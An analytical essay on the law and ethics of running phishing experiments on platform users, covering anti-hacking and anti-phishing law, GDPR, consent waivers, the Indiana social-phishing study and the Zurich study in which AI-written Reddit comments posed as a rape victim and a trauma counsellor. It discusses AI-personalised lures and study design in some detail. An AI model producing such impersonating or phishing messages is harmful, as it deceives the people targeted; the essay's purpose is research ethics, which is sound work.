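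In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. It added that using a pseudonym on a social network that bans pseudonyms is not enough for a federal charge. But the policy defines good-faith research as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw, and it is doubtful that a person's willingness to click counts as one. The policy also does not bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing.

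X has sued public-interest researchers under the federal anti-hacking law, as Keller notes, and platforms can also sue for breach of contract. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, an appeals court ruled in 2022 that scraping public profiles probably did not break the anti-hacking law. But later that year, a lower court found that hiQ, a data company, had breached LinkedIn's agreement by scraping and using fake profiles, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

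The risk under the anti-hacking law rises if the platform tells a researcher to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company kept using Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop, and got round a technical block. An appeals court held that this access was unauthorised. A researcher whose account is suspended should therefore end the experiment, even if that ruins the sample.

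### Anti-phishing, impersonation and trademark law

Unlike computer-misuse law, which protects computers, anti-phishing laws protect the people a lure deceives and the companies it imitates. California's Anti-Phishing Act of 2005 forbids posing as a business online, without its approval, to get people to provide identifying information such as passwords. It has no exception for research and does not require intent to steal.

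This law probably doesn't cover a link that only records a click, because the recipient provides no identifying information. It probably does cover a page that asks for a password in a real company's name, even if the researcher never stores the password. Each person affected can claim at least $5,000, so 30 people could claim $150,000, and the company could seek another $500,000. Measuring whether recipients enter a password is therefore legally riskier than measuring whether they click.

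Since 2011, it has been a crime in California to impersonate a real person online in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud another person. A harmless lure may not meet that test, but the researcher would have to argue about what counts as harm. Since 2024, a Federal Trade Commission rule has also banned falsely posing as a business or government body in commerce. The commission mostly lacks authority over non-profit universities, so the rule matters more to security companies that run such tests.

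Using a company's logo could also lead to a trademark claim. American trademark law mainly covers uses that confuse customers about goods or services, so a free academic study would have a reasonable defence, though arguing it in court might be expensive. Researchers can avoid most of these risks by inventing a company, but this makes the experiment less realistic, since real phishers often borrow names that people already trust.

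### Computer misuse and data protection in Europe

EU rules on hacking require member states to punish people who intentionally get past a security measure without permission. Sending someone a harmless link does not get past one, but capturing their password and trying it out would.

Some countries explicitly protect security researchers, but that protection may not cover phishing research. In December 2025 Portugal exempted good-faith researchers from punishment under its cybercrime law if they look for existing flaws and report them promptly. The exemption excludes phishing and other social engineering.

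Data protection law is harder to avoid. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018, ten years after Soghoian's paper. It covers information that people have made public, so a researcher needs a legal basis for building a profile from someone's posts. Consent is one possible basis, but a public university might instead rely on its public task, and a company on its legitimate interests, unless the interests of the people studied outweigh them. Political opinions receive extra protection, which would make a study like Bossetta's particularly hard to justify.

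The GDPR also requires researchers to tell people what data they hold and why. Researchers can delay or omit this for data taken from other sources, such as public profiles, if telling people would seriously impair the research. The rule for data collected directly from people had no such exception in 2025, although the European Commission proposed one that November. European data-protection authorities treat observing someone as direct collection, so a record of who clicked may well fall under the stricter rule. A covert experiment would then risk breaching that rule as soon as it recorded a click, even if the researchers explained the study fully afterwards.

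Studying Americans instead would not solve this for a European university, because the GDPR applies to its research wherever the participants live. Fines can reach €20 million, or 4% of worldwide turnover for a large company. Universities can reduce the risk by planning the study with their data-protection office, as Czybik and colleagues did in Braunschweig. But that study wrote to the university's own staff, and no equivalent office represents the users of a social platform.

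### Should researchers have a protected route?

The best argument for legally protecting honest researchers is that the present rules stop them much more effectively than they stop criminals, who ignore the platform terms that university ethics boards take seriously. As a result, platforms can report blocking huge numbers of accounts, but outsiders have no safe way to find out how many lures still get through or who clicks on them. The rules also do not keep users out of experiments altogether, because platforms already run their own.

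In the proceedings over access to data, X objected that people could pose as researchers to gather information for businesses or hostile governments, or to manipulate voters. The Commission answered that a law can grant access only to researchers who meet its conditions, and that X can still check who they are and block everyone else.

That answer is convincing for public data but weaker for lures. An impostor given permission to scrape can copy posts that were already visible, but one given permission to phish can harm users directly, using an account that the platform's security team has been told to leave alone. Real phishers might also start claiming to be researchers when users report them. And users who put up with strangers reading their public posts have not agreed to let strangers deceive them.

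A narrow legal route could meet some of these objections. A regulator could vet each experiment, as national regulators already vet requests for non-public data, and keep a list of the accounts and links involved. It could limit the number of recipients, ban the collection of passwords and require an immediate stop if someone came to harm. Legislators would have to create this route, since Article 40 does not provide for it. They could begin with tests that send lures only to people who have agreed in advance.

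### Running the trial with the platform

Working with a platform would avoid the breach of contract and improve the data. The platform could assign lures at random, record which ones arrived and exclude bots more reliably than an outsider can. It would also know enough about its users to check whether they resembled the people phishers target.

The US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study is the best-known example of such a partnership, although it did not concern phishing. Academics worked with Meta to change what consenting users saw around the election, for example by showing them posts in chronological order instead of posts chosen by Meta's algorithm. Meta agreed not to veto the findings, and the academics took no money from Meta. But Meta's staff handled the raw data, and the academics relied on them to learn what data existed.

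Michael Wagner, the project's appointed outside observer, described this arrangement in *Independence by Permission* (2023). He considered the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not recommend the partnership as a model for future studies. Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its ordinary feed during the study period, which may have affected the experiment's comparison group.

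The same thing could easily happen if the platform tightened or relaxed its filters during a phishing trial. The researchers would need a record of every filter change and the right to publish that record.

A platform can also influence the results by choosing which questions are tested. It might willingly help test whether a new warning reduces clicks. X would have less reason to help test whether its paid badge makes a lure more convincing, even though the Commission fined it €45 million over that badge. To guard against this influence, researchers could publish their plan before the trial, have a third party keep the random assignment and insist on publishing the results whatever they are. The platform could still refuse, and the public might never learn which trials it had turned down.

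## Ethics review, deception and consent

Researchers normally have to explain a study to people and get their consent before including them. In a phishing experiment this would bias the results, because people who know that a fake message is coming will look out for it. *To Deceive or not to Deceive* notes more generally that people tend to behave differently when they know someone is monitoring them. In *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments*, Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz described ethics and accuracy as "contradictory forces".

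Asking for consent first also changes who takes part. If a researcher writes to 1,000 users of a platform and 200 agree to join, those 200 are probably more trusting than the 800 who ignored a stranger's message, and trusting people may be easier to phish. Random assignment would still give a fair comparison among the 200, but the result might not apply to anyone else.

Covert phishing experiments therefore depend on a waiver of consent, which is an ethics body's permission to study people without asking them first.

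### When a review board can waive consent

In the United States, a regulation called the Common Rule covers research on people that most federal agencies fund or carry out, and many universities apply it to all their research. A university's institutional review board can waive consent under this rule if:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk, meaning roughly the harm or discomfort that people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine tests
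- the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver
- any identifiable private information they use has to be identifiable for the research to work
- the waiver will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare
- participants get relevant information afterwards, "whenever appropriate".

People receive real phishing messages all the time, so one more with a harmless link arguably adds nothing to the risks of daily life. This argument is reasonable for generic messages but weaker for personalised ones, because strangers do not research most people before writing to them.

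Whether an experiment needs a consent waiver also depends on its question. A study of volunteers who half expect a lure can give a cautious estimate of how many people are vulnerable. But uplift is a difference between arms, so the estimate could be biased if wariness affects one arm more than another, as the warning may have done in Braunschweig.

Computer researchers can also turn to the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. The Menlo Report takes three principles from older guidance on biomedical and behavioural research (respect for persons, beneficence and justice) and adds a fourth, respect for law and public interest. Under this non-binding guidance, researchers should consider everyone a study might affect, including people who never receive a message. They should also respect contracts as well as laws, which makes breaking a platform's terms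 an ethical question too.

Europe has no single equivalent of the American boards. Neither TU Braunschweig nor the institute that ran the trial there has one, which Czybik and colleagues describe as common in Europe. But the University of Copenhagen gave Bossetta ethics approval, and *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention* describes a phishing simulation at a Norwegian hospital that a regional medical ethics committee cleared. Companies testing their own staff do not need a board's approval at all, as CAIDA's *ethical phishing experiments have to lie?* (2009) pointed out. (CAIDA is an internet research centre in San Diego.)

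### The Indiana University study

One of the first phishing experiments to get a waiver took place at Indiana University in April 2005. *Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) describes how the researchers collected friendships from public social network pages and matched them with the university's address book. They then emailed students aged 18 to 24 a link to a website that asked for their university password. Some emails appeared to come from a friend, while a control group got the same message from an invented stranger with a university address.

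The site's own address clearly did not belong to the university. The university's login system checked whether each password was valid, and the researchers did not store any. They counted a success only when someone clicked and then entered a valid password:

| Apparent sender | Students targeted | Gave a valid password | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend | 487 | 349 | 72% |
| A stranger at the university | 94 | 15 | 16% |

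The difference in Indiana is 56 percentage points, plus or minus 8. The ratio is 4.5, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.2, well above the 1.5 to 2 that AI personalisation probably achieved in Braunschweig. However, the two trials personalised different things. The Indiana attack used the same wording for everyone and personalised only the sender, so it did not need a text generator.

A third group of 260 students was meant to receive a message forwarded by a friend. A coding error instead sent each message to the person named as its original author. Even so, 53% entered a valid password.

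Students who entered a password saw a false notice that the server was overloaded and they should try again later. Jagatic and colleagues wanted to know how many would stay deceived, and some students came back more than 80 times. This gave the researchers a second measurement but prolonged the deception near the end of the semester, when students were already under pressure.

The university's review board exempted the collection of public data from oversight, and gave the phishing itself a full review before waiving consent. The board expected "minimal to no real harm", according to *Anticipating Experimental Risks Using Surveys* (Schechter and Bravo-Lillo, 2014). After the experiment, the researchers sent a debriefing email that explained it and invited comments on an anonymous blog. They counted as participants both the 921 people who received messages and the 810 whose names were used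 as senders, 1,731 in total.

### What people objected to

The university's support centre received 30 complaints (1.7% of participants), and seven people asked the researchers to remove them from the study. These numbers are low, but they may understate the discontent. Nobody who wrote on the blog admitted to being fooled, and people too embarrassed to admit it may also have been too embarrassed to complain.

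The blog received 440 posts in three days before the researchers closed it. The published version of *Social Phishing* (2007) describes most of the posts as supportive, while Schechter and Bravo-Lillo call them mostly negative. Neither description is reliable evidence of what participants thought, because anyone could post anonymously and a popular technology site had drawn outsiders to the blog. Some of these outsiders insulted the students who complained.

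Some participants objected that the experiment was illegal or fraudulent and wanted the university to fire the researchers. Many thought the researchers had broken into their email accounts. Others understood that the information came from social networks but still considered its use a violation of their privacy. Some people whose names appeared as senders heard about the messages from friends and thought their computers had a virus, so they may have changed their passwords and installed security software for no reason.

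Peter Finn, who chaired the review board, and Markus Jakobsson, who led the study, later defended the study. In response to the privacy complaints, they wrote that participants showed "a lack of appreciation" that personal data on public forums is no longer private. They were right that anyone could read the data, but the complaints were also about how the researchers used it. Someone can accept that strangers may see a list of their friends and still object to a stranger writing to them in a friend's name.

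Schechter and Bravo-Lillo tested whether researchers could have predicted this reaction. In July 2014 they described several past experiments, as if they were still only proposals, to 3,539 American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks:

| Proposed experiment | Would not want someone they cared about included | Thought it should not go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Indiana's phishing study | 47% | 31% |
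| Facebook's study of users' moods | 43% | 33% |
| Fake password prompt during a paid online task | 28% | 15% |
| Fake security warning during a paid online task | 14% | 7% |

The respondents disliked the Indiana design about as much as Facebook's experiment, which had altered what users saw to test whether moods spread. The press was covering that experiment heavily at the time. Still, 57% would have let the Indiana study go ahead, including 34% who wanted the researchers to be cautious.

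The two bottom rows describe experiments by Schechter and Bravo-Lillo's team, which could present them sympathetically. This and respondents' familiarity with paid research may partly explain the low numbers. But respondents also predicted specific problems that had occurred in Indiana, such as a worried friend whose name appeared on a message. Such a survey does not affect click rates if the respondents are not also recipients, so a phishing researcher has little reason to skip it. After an early survey went badly, Schechter and Bravo-Lillo abandoned an experiment that had already been approved.

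### Is it ever better not to tell people?

Finn and Jakobsson also argued that researchers should perhaps not debrief people in covert phishing studies, because learning about the deception might harm them. They noted that the right to know the truth is "not a recognized absolute right". The Common Rule's phrase "whenever appropriate" allows this view. The view is easiest to accept for someone who deleted a generic lure without a thought, because the debriefing would tell them only that a university had tried to trick them.

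CAIDA considers the argument against debriefing self-defeating, because it makes people's likely anger at being deceived a reason to deceive them more completely. The Indiana study also shows a practical problem with the argument, since many people in it already knew something was wrong, and without a debriefing some would have gone on believing they had a virus.

CAIDA also suggested measuring how much consent changes behaviour. People who know they will be observed for the next hour will probably be careful, but they may forget about it if the study lasts a year. Researchers could apply this promising idea to platforms by asking users to join a year-long study of online safety and sending each person one lure in a randomly chosen month. If the gap between the arms stayed the same from the first month to the last, awareness of being studied would be unlikely to explain it. The sample would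 still include only people willing to join.

*Honesty in Human Subject Research* lists four purposes of debriefing: to correct false beliefs, relieve distress, justify the deception to the people deceived, and let them withdraw their data. Debriefing cannot replace consent, however, because nobody can consent to a deception after it has happened. A debriefing therefore may not make an otherwise wrong experiment acceptable.

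### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

The best-known recent test of AI personalisation on unsuspecting platform users studied persuasion rather than phishing, and sent nobody a harmful-looking link or a request for a password. It is relevant because it used AI-written messages and profiles of individual users without their consent, as an AI phishing experiment on a platform would.

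From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used semi-automated accounts to post AI-written comments in r/ChangeMyView. In this Reddit forum of almost four million users, people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a symbol called a delta to comments that change their view. *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers' unpublished summary, describes three randomly assigned kinds of comment:

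| What the AI had | Comments that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The post | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| The post and the writer's inferred traits | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Training on the forum's successful comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |

Another AI model had inferred each person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their earlier posts. Adding these traits made a difference of about one percentage point. If the groups were of equal size, the margin of error on that difference is about eight points, so the most intrusive part of the design had no detectable effect.

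Comments by the forum's ordinary users earned a delta only 3% of the time, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to receive those comments. They also excluded more than half of the 1,061 posts they had commented on because the posts were later deleted. If the AI's comments influenced which posts were deleted, excluding them could have biased the results.

A researcher read every comment before it went out to make sure it was not harmful. Even so, Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reported that some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers acknowledged breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments and apologised, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it.

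The researchers' summary said that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. But according to the university's account in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not legally binding, and the researchers went ahead without telling the users, the moderators or Reddit. An American board can refuse to waive consent, so "ethics approval" meant much less in Zurich than it would have in Indiana.

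The moderators revealed the experiment in late April 2025 and complained to the university. The ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first opposed suppressing the results, because it considered the insights important and the risks minimal. The researchers decided within days not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and said it was sending the university and the researchers formal legal demands. The university promised an investigation, stricter ethics reviews and coordination with online communities before future experiments.

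Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst breaches of research ethics she had ever seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University was concerned about the forum, which depends on people trusting that they are arguing with other people. Damage to that trust can affect users who never received an AI-written comment, and it does not appear in a count of complaints.

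In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, explained how she would have judged the project. Her conditions resemble those of the Common Rule: a risk no greater than that of daily life, no other way to answer the question, knowledge valuable enough to justify waiving consent, and a prompt debriefing with a chance to withdraw data. She thought that posing as a trauma therapist probably carried more than a low risk, though she admitted that she might not have predicted it as a reviewer.

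She would also have required permission from the moderators, just as researchers ask a school before studying it. Phishing researchers can get this permission more easily in a moderated group than among users who merely post on the same platform. Moderators who agreed would have to keep the experiment secret from their members, which many might refuse to do.

### Three substitutes for consent

Bossetta relied on ethics approval and a design meant to limit harm. His fake news story mentioned a political scandal but named no candidate or party, its picture used both parties' colours, and he published nothing that could identify a recipient. The text generator used only each person's own earlier words, which he also considered a safeguard, but an insulting message still angered one recipient.

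His article describes no debriefing. About four in five recipients did not click the link, so an explanation on the page behind it would not have reached most of the people who might have seen the false headline. The story's vague wording made it less harmful, but it was still a false report of a scandal in the last two weeks before an election.

The Braunschweig trial came closest to collective consent, because an elected staff council approved the training, including the rule that nobody could opt out. Hurst wanted similar permission from Reddit's moderators. Citing the Menlo Report's principle of beneficence, Czybik and colleagues also argued that the trial added little risk because the university would have sent its staff generic phishing emails anyway.

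That argument works well for the generic arms but does not fully cover the personalised ones, since ordinary training would not have involved searching the web for each employee and having a language model write a profile. Czybik and colleagues addressed this separately by keeping the data on secured servers, deleting it after the study and never linking clicks to individuals. A platform experiment cannot rely on the same argument, because its users have no staff council and no duty to attend training.

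Volunteers can agree to a study whose purpose the researchers partly conceal. In the fake-warning experiment in Schechter and Bravo-Lillo's survey, participants knew they were taking part in university research but not that it was about security. After the debriefing, 93% of the 764 who answered thought the experiment should definitely or probably go ahead, and 3% thought it should not. People who were upset may have been less likely to answer, but the survey is still much better evidence of acceptance than a lack of complaints.

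Of these options, partly concealed consent is the easiest to defend on a platform. However, the cover story can affect the results, as it may have done in the study by Heiding and colleagues, where volunteers expected marketing emails.

### What personalisation adds to the risk

To personalise a phishing message, researchers must collect information about the recipient as well as an address. Good experimental design extends this collection to more people, because those sent generic messages must also have public information so that the groups are comparable. A two-by-two experiment on 1,200 users may involve collecting facts about all 1,200 to send personalised messages to 600. A leak of this information would also harm people who received only a generic message or ignored a personalised one.

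Combining public facts about a person can reveal something they never published. The Zurich researchers inferred ethnicity and politics from people's posting histories, and Bossetta sorted users by party. A wrong inference can also hurt, for example if a message assumes that its reader belongs to a group they dislike. The Indiana board's decision to exempt data collection was understandable, since each fact was already public, but a board that reviews data collection and messaging separately could miss these risks, because the inferences are made after the data is collected and before the messages are sent.

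A language model may generate an offensive message that no researcher intended. Czybik and colleagues removed four of the roughly 4,000 emails that language models wrote for a trial. At that rate, a trial arm of 300 unreviewed messages would have about a one-in-four chance of containing at least one such message. On a social platform, the message might be a public post, which others could see and copy before the researcher deleted it.

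Personalisation can also involve people who are not recipients. The Indiana study had nearly as many impersonated senders as recipients, and these senders faced questions from their friends about messages they had not written. Researchers can avoid this harm by inventing a sender, but then they leave out what may be the most effective kind of personalisation, the use of a friend's name. In the Indiana study, the success rate was 72% when the sender appeared to be a friend and 16% when the sender was an invented stranger.

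### What each safeguard costs the measurement

Human review of every message is the best protection against offensive text, and in Braunschweig it removed too few emails to affect the click rate. With a less reliable system, rejections could distort the result. Suppose reviewers reject 10% of an AI's messages, nobody would have clicked on those, and 10% of recipients click on the rest. The experiment would report a click rate of 10%, but an attacker who sent every message would get 9%. Researchers can correct for this as they would for a model's refusals, by keeping the intended recipients in their assigned arm and reporting the number of rejections. Reviewers also need clear criteria, since the Zurich team read every comment and still let the false identities through.

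A harmless landing page protects people who click, but its content can also affect the other recipients. If the page reveals the experiment immediately, as in Braunschweig, people who click are spared worry but can warn others who have not yet opened their messages. A neutral page, such as the Google home page in the SNAP_R pilot, does not reveal the experiment but leaves people puzzled. Sending all the messages within a short period leaves less time for warnings, although a platform is more likely to notice a burst of messages.

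Recording only clicks is the safest choice, but it doesn't measure whether people go on to enter their passwords, which is the step that leads to a loss. Researchers could record that someone started typing in the password box without transmitting what they typed, but this would also count people who enter nonsense. Indiana's method counted only valid passwords, but it relied on hundreds of students typing theirs into a strange website. One of Schechter and Bravo-Lillo's respondents worried that hackers could steal such data from the researchers.

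Storing only totals for each arm protects people if the data leaks. It also prevents researchers from checking later whether factual errors or an awkward message put particular people off, so they need to decide beforehand which groups to compare. Researchers also cannot remove a person's data on request, which is another safeguard, because they cannot tell which data is theirs.

Letting participants withdraw can bias the result. If 36 of 300 people click and a quarter of them then withdraw out of embarrassment, the click rate falls from 12% to 9.3%. In the Indiana study, seven withdrawals out of 1,731 could hardly have changed the result. Reporting the number of withdrawals from each arm would let readers judge how large the bias could be.

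Researchers can usually debrief soon without losing much. In Indiana, 70% of the successful logins happened in the first 12 hours. If both groups responded at that pace, stopping at 12 hours would have given success rates of about 50% and 11%, still a clear difference. Baillon and colleagues debriefed all participants at the Dutch ministry the day after the last lure. They explained the study's purpose and design, how they had protected people's privacy, and where to send questions. They also reassured staff that entering personal details would have no consequences.

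A ministry can always reach its own staff, but a researcher on a social platform may lose the only means of contacting participants. If the platform suspends the researcher's account, this can block the debriefing as well as the remaining lures. Opening a second account may break the platform's rules, and a message from another stranger claiming that the earlier one was research would look like phishing. A notice on a university website would reach few participants.

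Researchers need to arrange the debriefing before they send the first lure, ideally with a platform or group moderators who agree to deliver it even if the researchers' accounts are suspended. If nobody agrees, the review board should assume that many recipients will never learn about the deception, and decide whether the experiment would still be acceptable.
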